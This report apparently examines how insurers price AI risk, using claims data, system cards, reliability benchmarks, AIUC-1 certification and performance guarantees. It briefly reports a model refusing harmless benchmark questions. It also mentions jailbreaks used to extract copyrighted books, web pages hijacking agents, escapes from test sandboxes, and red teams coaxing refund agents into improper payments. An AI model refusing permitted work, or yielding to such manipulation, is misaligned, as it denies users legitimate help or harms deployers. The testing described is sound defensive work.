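| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 0.36 | 3.08 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 0.08 | 1.03 | 92% |

The figures for human drivers are based on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles* (Musselwhite, 2024) reports that Waymo also had far fewer claims than the latest human-driven cars with driver-assistance systems.

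Nine claims is a small sample, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. If claims occur independently at a constant rate, they follow a Poisson distribution, and a 95% confidence interval for nine observed claims runs from about 4 to 17. Compared with the 78 expected claims, that is a reduction of 78% to 95%. For the two injury claims, both still open when the study came out, the range is 72% to 99%. An earlier comparison by Waymo (2023) and Swiss Re found 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for humans, but it covered only 3.8 million miles and so included only about three claims.

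Insurers can use these numbers directly in the premium formula. A robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year would produce about 0.018 property damage claims, compared with 0.15 for human drivers over the same distance. The insurer also needs an average cost per claim. Ordinary motor insurance claims are a good starting point for that estimate, because a dented door costs about the same to repair whether a robotaxi or a human was driving.

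Several conditions made this possible. Waymo records every mile, so exposure is known. People whose cars are hit have a strong reason to claim, so most sizeable losses probably reach an insurer. Swiss Re already had a very large record of human driving, also measured in miles, and the 2023 study adjusted it for location by zip code. For an office agent, by contrast, it isn't even clear whether to measure exposure in messages, tasks or dollars handled, and nobody seems to have counted how often human call-centre workers wrongly promise refunds.

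Even Waymo's record provides little evidence about the rarest losses. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would cause about 0.3 deaths in 25.3 million miles. An insurer could not use a study of that size to determine whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

### Proposals for better data

CSIS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a two-track incident database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other aviation workers confidentially report mistakes. It calls this the cheapest of its recommendations and says the others depend on it, because the database would supply the missing data on frequency and severity. Voluntary reports alone could not supply that data. The aviation reports are very good for discovering hazards, but NASA, which runs the system,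 warns that they cannot show how common a problem is, since nobody knows what share of events people report.

Trout and colleagues propose requiring companies to disclose severe AI incidents, much as US securities rules do for cyber incidents, and having NIST collect anonymous, voluntary reports of other incidents. They also propose that insurers pool their claims data, as cyber insurers do through a company called CyberAcuView. The pooled data looks the most useful for pricing because insurers know how many policies they have sold and how much they paid on each claim, so they can calculate how often claims occur per policy and how many dollars they cost. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to work with model providers to track how much each policyholder uses AI, which would provide a measure of use closer to the miles Waymo's cars drive.

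Pooled claims can be valuable even when the total number of uses is unknown. The Closed Claims Project collected malpractice cases involving anaesthesia and studied what had gone wrong. It could not calculate a risk per operation because it had no count of the operations that had gone well. But Trout and colleagues say the best practices that came out of it helped to reduce deaths sharply and make insurance more available. They suggest that AI insurers could similarly require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim.

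Some governments are moving towards compulsory incident reporting. California's SB 53 makes developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents, but the law targets catastrophic risks and would not capture an ordinary chatbot error. Bot Mutiny reports that Australia plans mandatory AI safety reporting after an incident involving an OpenAI agent at a government agency. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists insurance pricing as one use of incident reports, citing a paper by AIUC's Kvist and Dattani.

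Even a good record would age quickly as models change, which is one reason Trout and colleagues want insurers to use tests alongside it.

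## Why is a test that decides a model's release not enough for an insurer?

The most detailed public tests of AI come from the companies that build the models. When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in testing. The test results help Anthropic decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. An underwriter can also learn from a system card, but usually not from the results that matter most to the release decision.

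### One system card, two readers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone. Mythos has weaker safeguards, and organisations must apply to use it.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 judged, with some uncertainty, that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2. The company decided that the next version, 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either.

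Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the weaker Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

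For a release committee, this is evidence that the model helps experts a great deal but still falls short of the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not explained how much higher the number would have had to be to change it.

An underwriter would struggle to use any of these figures, because saving 15 days of work is not a loss. To estimate an expected loss from them, an insurer would need to know how many users would try to build a weapon, how often the safeguards would stop them, how often the rest would succeed, and how much damage they would do. The exercise wasn't designed to estimate any of these.

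Another finding in the same passage is much more useful for insuring a consultancy or a law firm. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 sometimes cites literature with only shallow relevance and overestimates how novel a minor variation is. A consultant who passed that work on to a client could easily face a professional liability claim. The underwriter would want to know how often these failures of judgement occur in the consultant's kind of work, but in the quoted passage Anthropic describes them only as "subtle yet pervasive".

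The cybersecurity results are also hard for an insurer to use. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. A release committee could take this as a reason to reserve the less restricted version for vetted users. But an underwriter insuring a software company could not tell from the score whether to raise or lower the premium. Criminals with a similar model would find more flaws in the company's products, but if the company has access to Mythos, it could find and fix them first.

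Sometimes even the release decision is disputed. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. Mowshowitz objects, citing an estimate by the testing organisation METR that AI is making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast. This matters to an underwriter only indirectly, because faster research would make test results go out of date sooner.

### Thresholds and rates

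A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it has a dangerous capability at all. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in every 1,000 attempts. Someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting them at least once, so the developer is right to worry about even a very low success rate, and it makes sense for testers to push the model as hard as they can.

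An accountancy firm whose staff never ask a model about weapons has practically no expected loss from the model's ability to help with them. But if the firm also uses an agent to approve customer refunds, and the agent wrongly approves one in every 1,000, then at 200,000 refunds a year and $80 each, those mistakes cost $16,000 a year. The insurer needs to know that error rate, even though it would not cross any weapons threshold.

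In practice, release gates are less binary than this contrast suggests. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both kinds of weapon with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. According to *Section 2*, a summary of one of Anthropic's earlier evaluations, the company has put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk since the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This probably improves release decisions, but it doesn't help insurers much with pricing, because a judgement that the overall risk of catastrophe is low doesn't show how often ordinary mistakes happen.

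A test that decides release can also rest on too little evidence to estimate a failure rate. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the 5.1 card, says that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Three experts may be enough to notice that a plan would not work, but they are too few to estimate how often a rare failure occurs.

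### The same model in different products

Fable and Mythos share one model, and comparing them shows that capability alone reveals little about risk. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For most business uses, the two should perform almost identically.

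Mythos and Fable can still pose very different risks. Which risk is greater depends on the policy, and a capability score would not settle it. A laboratory employee who wanted to misuse the model would face fewer obstacles with Mythos than with Fable, so an insurer covering the laboratory should ask who can log in and what they may do. For an insurer covering Anthropic, Fable could conceivably be the greater concern despite its safeguards, because far more people can use it and Anthropic has not vetted them all.

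Customers can also change how the safeguards work. When a query triggers Fable's safeguards, a weaker model often answers it instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that most Claude applications automatically send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. But companies that connect their own software to the model have to configure this themselves. A hospital's product might use Fable for most questions and an older model for some medical ones, so its insurer would need tests of both.

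A model's performance also depends on the deployer's data. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) summarises a panel held by the trade association techUK, at which Sue Turner, who has served as a non-executive director of an insurer, discussed the property company Zillow. Its algorithm for pricing houses worked in testing but lost $300 million in market conditions that its training data didn't cover. A developer cannot test a model in advance for every customer's conditions, because it doesn't have their data and may not know what they will use the model for. Some insurers therefore ask for tests of the finished system.

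### Humanity's First Exam

Release evaluations mostly measure the best a model can do. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tried to measure how reliably models do easy things. They wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and questions in the same group differ only in details such as names, order or layout.

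A model's score is usually the share of single attempts it gets right. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. They based this on six attempts at each question. If a model gets a question right five times out of six, its single-attempt score on that question is 83%. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those attempts leave out the mistake, so the estimated chance of four correct answers is one in three.

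The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The table compares five of the 18 models tested. Its last column shows the expected result if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
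| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The expected number of mistakes depends only on the single-try error rate, so insurers should not simply use the lower score. If these questions were typical of a customer's work, Opus 5.5 would make four times as many mistakes as Astra (8.8% against 2.2%), and an insurer could use those rates to estimate the average loss.

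The second score also matters because many agents do work in which one mistake spoils the whole job, such as making a payment, which requires reading the name, amount and account number correctly. An insurer that counts exposure in completed jobs needs to know the chance that every step goes right, which is lower than the chance for any single step.

The score also helps show whether mistakes are scattered or concentrated. All five models did much better than the predictions in the last column, which means their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Astra is an extreme case. Its chance of answering the same question correctly four times in a row was 97.5%, almost the same as its single-try score, so it fails mostly on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions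 it got right only sometimes.

If a model always misreads one invoice layout, a deployer whose invoices use that layout could suffer thousands of losses, while another deployer using the same model suffers none. The average error rate across both might be low, but an insurer could lose a lot on the first deployer's policy. Such weaknesses are also hard to find by testing similar cases. Among the top 12 models, failing one question in a group of similar questions only weakly predicted failing the others, so a test with one version of an invoice may miss a problem with another.

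An underwriter still could not use 86% as a claims rate, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one model had failed. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the test gave models no tools and only one turn to answer. An agent that handles refunds entirely in text might do much better, or much worse if it has to hold a long conversation. The human volunteers also made mistakes, answering the original question from each group correctly 90.8% of the time. An insurer deciding whether an AI system is riskier than the clerk it replaces would need to compare the two on the clerk's actual work.

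More capable models aren't necessarily more reliable. Google's mid-range Neon did better than its flagship Carbon, and Opus 5.5 did worse than Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus refused some harmless questions. Trout and colleagues argue that the capabilities of AI agents are improving faster than their reliability. If so, a customer who switches to a more powerful model could give it more important work before it is reliable enough.

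### Changes during a policy

A release test happens before launch, but a business insurance policy typically runs for a year, and the model can change during that time. In the five months after launching Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended access to the model, restored it, loosened its biology safeguards and replaced it with two newer versions.

A policy needs to specify more than the model's name, because the model's safeguards can change after release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A customer using Fable 5 throughout therefore had a product that behaved differently in September than in July. This may well have been an improvement for most customers,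 such as a medical research company that would have had fewer interruptions. But any earlier test of how often the safeguards stopped that company's work, or stopped a malicious user, would have been out of date.

A model's reliability can change a lot between versions. When all 16 answers had to be right, Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on Humanity's First Exam, and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about two months later, scored 73.7%. An insurer that priced a customer's coverage on a September test might have been charging far too much by December. The next update could also make the product worse at the task the insurer covers, even if most scores rise.

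A business that had built its service on Fable 5 could also have lost income while the model was suspended, however well the model had performed in tests. To estimate that loss, an underwriter would need to know whether the business had a second model ready.

Model drift can also make a deployed system worse without anyone changing it. Buckley reports that the techUK panel's wish list for companies that test AI therefore included ways to verify that a system still meets the standard after passing.

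### Comparing results from different companies

An underwriter with one applicant using an Anthropic model and another using an OpenAI model would like to compare the models on the same test. The companies' own figures rarely allow this. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, each lab's scores are based on different tasks, so the 15-point gap may be due more to the tasks than to the models. The same table gives no score from OpenAI or Google for CVE Rediscovery.

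Two ways of scoring the same tasks can rank models differently. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders used a fixed list of criteria. But Opus led 1800 to 1785 on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. An underwriter would have to decide which score better predicts a dissatisfied client, and it isn't obvious that either does.

A model's score can also depend on its effort setting, which many models have and which controls how much they reason before answering. More reasoning costs more. Anthropic's table generally uses the highest setting available, but one of its scores for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from the medium setting. Testing at the highest setting makes sense when developers are looking for dangerous capabilities, but customers often have good reason to choose a cheaper one. Kelly and colleagues found that reducing the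 effort lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for 16 correct answers from 67.6% to 35.3% but made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Neon's. An insurer that relied on the published figure could badly misprice cover for a customer who had turned the setting down.

How a test counts refusals also matters to an insurer. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, which seems right for a test of whether a model can do easy tasks. Only Anthropic's models refused any questions, and leaving refusals out of the count would have raised Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%. A refusal is usually harmless to an insurer that covers false statements, because the model has said nothing false. But if a refusal stops an automated process, an insurer that covers lost income could have to pay for the resulting loss.

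Thresholds differ between companies and change over time. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels do not correspond to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, so a model below OpenAI's top threshold and a model below Anthropic's have not passed the same test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be well justified, but an insurer could not assume that "below the threshold" means the same thing before and after them.

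Outsiders often cannot check the results either. *Review of the CB risk determination* calls it highly concerning that Anthropic did not ask third parties to verify its claim that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Secrecy is sometimes justified for weapons tests, since a full account could help somebody build a weapon, but it is harder to justify for ordinary performance tests. Philip Dawson of the AI insurer Armilla, which began by evaluating AI systems, told the techUK panel that testing methods are still split among competing initiatives. Armilla would benefit commercially from a common method, but his complaint is consistent with what the developers publish.

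Outsiders can get around this problem by running the same test on several companies' models, as Humanity's First Exam does with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. An example closer to an insured loss is *Extracting books from production language models*, in which Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get four companies' models to reproduce copyrighted books. They gave each model the start of a passage, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 76.8% of the book nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, without jailbreaking either model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after a jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed many more jailbreak attempts and then stopped at 4.0%.

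For an insurer that covers copyright claims, these results are far more relevant than a weapons test, because an author can sue over a copied book. But the researchers adjusted the settings for each model, so the percentages are not a strict ranking. They also set out to extract the books, which few customers of an insured business would do. The study therefore gives a good idea of how bad the copying can be, but very little of how often it happens in normal use. All four models are now old, and an underwriter would need to repeat the test on their successors.

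### What release evaluations do offer

Release evaluations can give insurers early warning of risks that past claims do not yet reflect. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help. A cyber insurer could not have calculated a new premium from that announcement, but it could have asked customers how quickly they install security updates and reconsidered how many policies to sell to those that take months. It is less clear whether insurers can respond in a similar way to warnings about catastrophic capabilities.

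System cards also contain more than the results that decide a release. The card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on prompt injection, escapes from restricted test environments and the model's behaviour in pilot use, according to Mowshowitz. These are much more relevant to a deployer's likely losses than the weapons tests are. An underwriter could use them to choose what to test in the customer's own product. For example, if a card shows that web pages can sometimes hijack the model, the insurer should find out whether the customer's agent reads web pages and can also send money.

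For an insurer covering the developer itself, evaluations are evidence of how careful the developer was. Someone injured by a model may have to show that its developer was negligent, and a record of serious tests, followed by safeguards based on the results, would help the developer's defence. The same record could help the injured person if it shows that the developer knew about a danger and released the model anyway. An underwriter should therefore examine what the developer did after each bad result as closely as the result itself.

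Release tests are weaker evidence when the company buying insurance uses the model rather than develops it, because Anthropic's diligence does not show that a hospital or law firm was careful. The underwriter can ask whether the company read the model's system card and acted on it. A consultancy that knows its model cites irrelevant literature and has someone check every reference is a better risk than one that has not read the card.

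## What tests do AI insurers require, and who runs them?

Before a company can buy insurance through AIUC, its AI agent goes through thousands of simulated attacks. Munich Re studies how accurately a model does one particular job, and Testudo relies mainly on data about lawsuits. Whatever the method, an underwriter needs some basic facts about the system to interpret a test result.

### Questions before tests

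Underwriters already ask applicants about their revenue, sector and customers. Trout and colleagues suggest further questions about the AI system, such as whether customers or only staff use it, how open-ended its work is, whether it works with other agents, and whether it recommends actions or carries them out. An agent that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve can make the same mistakes as one that sends the money itself, but the clerk has a chance to catch them.

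Some answers let an insurer calculate the maximum loss before anyone runs a test. In July 2026, AIUC responded to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* suggests tracking the largest transaction an agent can make, how many transactions it can make in a given time, and how long it would take to detect and contain a mistake. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $200, at most 50 times an hour, and staff would stop a fault within six hours. Wrong refunds could then cost at most $60,000 per fault, however badly the model behaved. This assumes that the agent cannot get around the limits, which a test can check.

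Many applicants will say that a human oversees the agent. Trout and colleagues would ideally want to see override rates, or how often the human rejects the agent's proposals. If a supervisor approved all 10,000 proposals last year, the agent may be excellent, or the supervisor may not be reading the proposals.

Trout and colleagues think some of the most valuable information is who on the staff is responsible for AI risk, what powers they have, and whether they understand the safeguards. An underwriter might ask that person to explain the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three permissions: to process untrusted input, access private data, and communicate externally or make important internal changes. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft.

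Applicants often fill in questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and an annual form describes the applicant at only one moment. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters considered their policyholders' AI risk management adequate. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap only suggests misplaced trust, but it is a good reason to check applicants' answers.

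### Four kinds of test

Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test that could provide this check. Suppose an airline wants to insure an agent that handles refunds.

The underwriter could start with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions used to compare models. The scores might show that the airline's model follows instructions better than a rival's, but not whether the agent understands the airline's refund rules. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but too blunt for pricing a particular deployment.

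A performance evaluation would test the airline's own agent on a realistic mix of refund requests, including long conversations if customers have them, and count its wrong decisions.

In red teaming, testers would try to talk the agent into paying refunds it should refuse, to see how large a loss could get. Trout and colleagues recommend that red teams keep trying over many turns, since a model that refuses the first request may comply by the tenth. The agent's process for handing a difficult customer to a human may also work in a short test but fail after prolonged manipulation.

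Chaos testing means deliberately introducing faults into a system to see how it responds. Netflix, Amazon and Google pioneered the method to make their computer systems more reliable. If an airline uses one AI agent to look up bookings and another to send payments, a tester could make the first return an invented ticket price. The payment agent might detect the error and alert someone, or it might send the money. The test shows an underwriter whether a small fault can spread between agents and cause a large loss, which testing each agent separately could miss. Chaos testing is probably less useful for a single agent with few connections to other systems.

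Grading thousands of test conversations by hand would be slow, so testers may use another language model as a judge. The University of Edinburgh's Edinburgh Futures Institute recommends statistical checks on these judges for bias and consistency. Without these checks, an insurer might mistake the judge's errors for those of the AI agent being tested.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the certification standard that AIUC maintains for AI agents. The version released on 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six areas:

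| Area | Requirements | Examples | What outside testers check at least every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep customers' data separate, prevent leaks of personal data | No test required |
| Security | 10 | Control access, block unauthorised actions | Resistance to attacks such as prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Test before launch, prevent harmful answers | Harmful answers, answers outside the agent's role, other high-risk outputs the company has identified |
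| Reliability | 4 | Prevent false outputs, restrict the use of tools | False outputs, unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures, keep logs, vet suppliers | No test required |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | No test required |

Six of AIUC-1's 51 requirements call for regular outside tests of an AI agent's behaviour. The others mostly concern safeguards and procedures, which auditors can check through documents, software settings and logs. The requirements contain 130 more specific controls, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide published by ElevenLabs. Half of these controls are mandatory and half are optional, depending on what the agent does. A voice agent, for instance, is tested for risks specific to voice.

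Certification usually takes four to eight weeks and has four stages:

1. The company and an auditor decide which agent to assess and what evidence they need, and look for gaps in its safeguards.
2. The company fixes the gaps. Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that AIUC's team helps with this.
3. AIUC attacks the agent in its production system, looking for problems such as false outputs, data leaks and unsafe use of tools.
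4. The auditor assesses the evidence. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

AIUC accredits the auditors, the first of which was Schellman, an American audit firm. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the applicant's governance and operational controls. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. Underwriters normally see far less than this in an application.

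AIUC's submission shows how this would work for an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund. The company provides evidence of which tools the agent may use, what its transaction limits are, and how it has used the tools so far. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority or reach restricted data. The report records the pass criteria, the failures, the fixes and the retest results.

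AIUC-1 is weaker evidence about catastrophic misuse. To meet the two requirements in its Society area, a company need only "implement or document" guardrails, and no outsider has to test them every quarter. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in both this area and Safety. The lack of a weapons test hardly matters for an airline's refund agent, but an insurer covering a general-purpose agent open to the public should want to see the guardrails working.

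A certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor checks all the controls again after a year. Under the six testing requirements, companies must record and track their fixes, but there is no pass mark and no penalty for failing a quarterly test. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between. A company that fixed its problems would keep its certificate and insurance terms, while one that didn't could face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. An insurer would need to write these consequences into the policy, because a company could fail its second-quarter tests and still hold a valid certificate. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises a certified company's customers to ask for the latest quarterly results, which insurers should also do.

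When AIUC launched, it said that audit results would directly determine the cost and availability of insurance, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Limebear reports that the tests produce pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and that the applicant receives a full audit report. AIUC has the results when it offers a policy because it runs the tests, but the insurer that funds the claims relies on AIUC or the applicant to share them. A summary might be enough to approve an application, but pricing the policy well would require details of individual failures, since one wrongly paid refund of $5,000 can matter more than 50 rude answers.

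### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs, which makes software for AI voice agents, announced its AIUC-backed policy in February 2026. The company counts 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios based on documented AI failures. This matches reports that its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks. ElevenLabs says the tests confirmed its agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment" but does not give a pass rate, the policy limit or the insurer's name.

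The total averages only 417 tests per category. If an agent passed all 417 independent tests in a category, its true failure rate under those attacks could be as high as 0.7%, at 95% confidence. Few ordinary callers attack a voice agent, so its failure rate on real calls could be much lower. But the tests may miss faults that appear only in routine work, such as mishearing an address.

It is also unclear how much the tests show about each insured agent. ElevenLabs says its technology powers more than three million voice agents, which its customers configure for jobs from sales to scheduling. Even if the underlying platform is sound, a customer can give its agent bad instructions or access to a sensitive database. AIUC warns in its submission that a provider's certificate does not show that a particular deployment has the right configuration and controls.

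Customers can have their own agents certified, and ElevenLabs says its platform already meets up to 75% of the requirements. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified an agent that answers enquiries around the clock. According to Limebear, certification took four weeks, but setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. If it takes that little staff time, an insurer could reasonably ask any customer with a high-risk agent to get it certified. Requiring certification for three million agents would be excessive, since many of them probably do little more than book appointments.

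### Munich Re's performance guarantee

Munich Re's aiSure usually covers the compensation an AI vendor owes its customers when a model misses a guaranteed level of performance. A company can also insure itself against poor performance by a model it uses internally.

The vendor and its customer must first agree on a metric, such as the share of fraudulent card payments the model catches, and on the level that counts as a failure. Mosaic, an insurer that offers aiSure cover with Munich Re, sets this threshold separately for each risk. Its head of AI underwriting, Dennis Bertram, told The Royal Gazette that the threshold depends on the model and the guarantee given to the customer. The podcast Data Science Conversations lists guarantees of 99.9% for preventing card fraud and 100% for detecting faults in solar panels. Under a 100% guarantee, a single missed fault could trigger a payment, though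 Munich Re presumably doesn't expect the model to be perfect.

Munich Re then examines how the vendor developed the model, whether the training data represent the cases the model will handle, and how the vendor updates and monitors it. It also analyses the model's inputs and outputs. In an interview published by Emerj, Munich Re's Michael Berger said the aim is to estimate the probability distribution of the metric. The average alone would not be enough to set a threshold, because the insurer needs to know how often the model's performance will fall below that threshold.

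For example, suppose a fraud detector catches 97% of fraudulent payments in an average month, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the monthly results follow a normal distribution, it will fall below a 96% guarantee in about one month in six, and below a 95% guarantee in about one month in 44. Munich Re could insure either guarantee, but at very different prices. It says a model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium.

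Model drift can make this estimate out of date. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two causes. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a lender whose model was trained on salaried applicants starts to receive many from the self-employed. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. For example, a borrower with a given income and debt may be more likely to default after interest rates rise.

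Even a small drift can be expensive. If the fraud detector's average slipped from 97% to 96%, it would miss the 95% guarantee about seven times as often. Munich Re checks for drift before it sells the policy, but it can also insure the remaining risk. Its cover for MKIII, which makes a loan model for credit unions, includes losses from data drift and changes in borrowers' behaviour, both of which can make the vendor's test results out of date.

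Claims are simpler than in liability insurance. Reinsurance News reports that Munich Re can settle them quickly from measured performance, without a long investigation. This works only if someone can establish what the AI's correct output would have been. Cardholders usually report fraudulent payments within weeks, but a bad loan may take years to default. An accuracy rate is even harder to agree on for a chatbot that discusses anything a customer raises. Munich Re offers separate liability cover for false outputs and copyright infringement by generative AI.

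### Armilla and Testudo

Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder, which means it can accept risks on behalf of Lloyd's syndicates. According to a directory entry published by Lloyd's, Armilla's expertise in "independent model evaluation and regulatory-grade audits" enables it to underwrite AI, but that phrase is too broad to identify specific tests.

Armilla says its policy covers legal costs and liabilities when an AI application fails to perform as intended, including through serious errors, hallucinations and other inaccuracies. An evaluator would therefore have to establish at the start what the application should do and how well it does it, or there would be little basis for deciding later that it had underperformed. Because the policy covers liability, Armilla also needs to judge which errors are likely to lead to a dispute.

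Testudo starts from court cases and does less testing of the applicant's system. From lawsuits, an underwriter can learn which industries and uses of AI attract claims, what plaintiffs allege and, when a settlement or award is public, roughly how much a claim costs. The underwriter can compare this information with an application form without seeing any code. This suits Testudo's customers, because a business that uses another company's model usually cannot give a tester access to it.

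But an insurer can't use court records to tell apart two hospitals that use the same chatbot when only one has nurses check its answers. Like other records of past AI losses, court records also become outdated quickly, although a court's legal reasoning could still apply to a newer model. Litigation data are probably most useful for deciding which kinds of customer to insure and which claims to exclude. To choose between similar customers, Testudo would need to know more about their safeguards.

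### Which results can an underwriter compare?

The most detailed assessments also cost the most. An AIUC-1 applicant may spend weeks repairing its safeguards and collecting evidence, and Munich Re needs detailed data and experts who can analyse them. A vendor that sells one model to hundreds of customers can spread this cost across them, but a small business with one chatbot cannot. Trout and colleagues concede that thorough AI underwriting is currently too labour-intensive for many customers. A questionnaire backed by litigation data is much cheaper but gives the insurer less information about the particular system.

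How much a test reveals depends on access as well as effort. A tester who can only talk to an AI refund agent may discover that it made a wrong payment, while one who can read its logs may also learn why. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge meaningfully lower premiums to companies that allow deeper access. They acknowledge that access creates security risks and extra work for the applicant.

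Test results are easiest to compare over time when the test stays the same. Munich Re can measure the same metric every month, so a fall from 97% to 95% has a clear meaning. AIUC updates its standard and testing methods to keep up with new attacks, so if an agent passes 98% of its tests in July and 95% in October, the agent may have got worse or the attacks may have got better. These updates are worthwhile because companies could otherwise tune their agents to a familiar test, but AIUC would need to keep some tests constant to show a trend.

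Comparing two applicants is harder. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company decides which product to certify and what to include. One airline might submit an agent that can send money and another an agent that only answers questions, and both could pass. Munich Re's thresholds are also hard to compare, because a 99.9% guarantee on card fraud and a 100% guarantee on solar panels concern different errors with different costs.

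Fire insurance offers a partial solution. The Insurance Services Office scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can fight fires, based on factors such as equipment, training and water supply. Property insurers use these scores widely. Trout and colleagues propose a similar score for AI agents that would combine their safeguards, monitoring, test results and governance. Insurers can check the weights in a fire score against a long record of fires, but they don't yet know which AI safeguards reduce claims, so a single number for AI might look more precise than it is.

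### Monitoring during the policy

Even with quarterly tests, a company that changes its agent at a random time will wait about six and a half weeks on average for the next test. AIUC's submission therefore recommends reassessing an agent after any important change, such as a new model version, different instructions, access to another tool or a higher spending limit. The company would repeat only the affected tests if it could show that the rest of the system was unchanged. AIUC-1 also requires companies to decide which changes need formal approval, and gives a 10% change in test performance as an example. An insurer could require prompt notice of such changes as a condition of cover.

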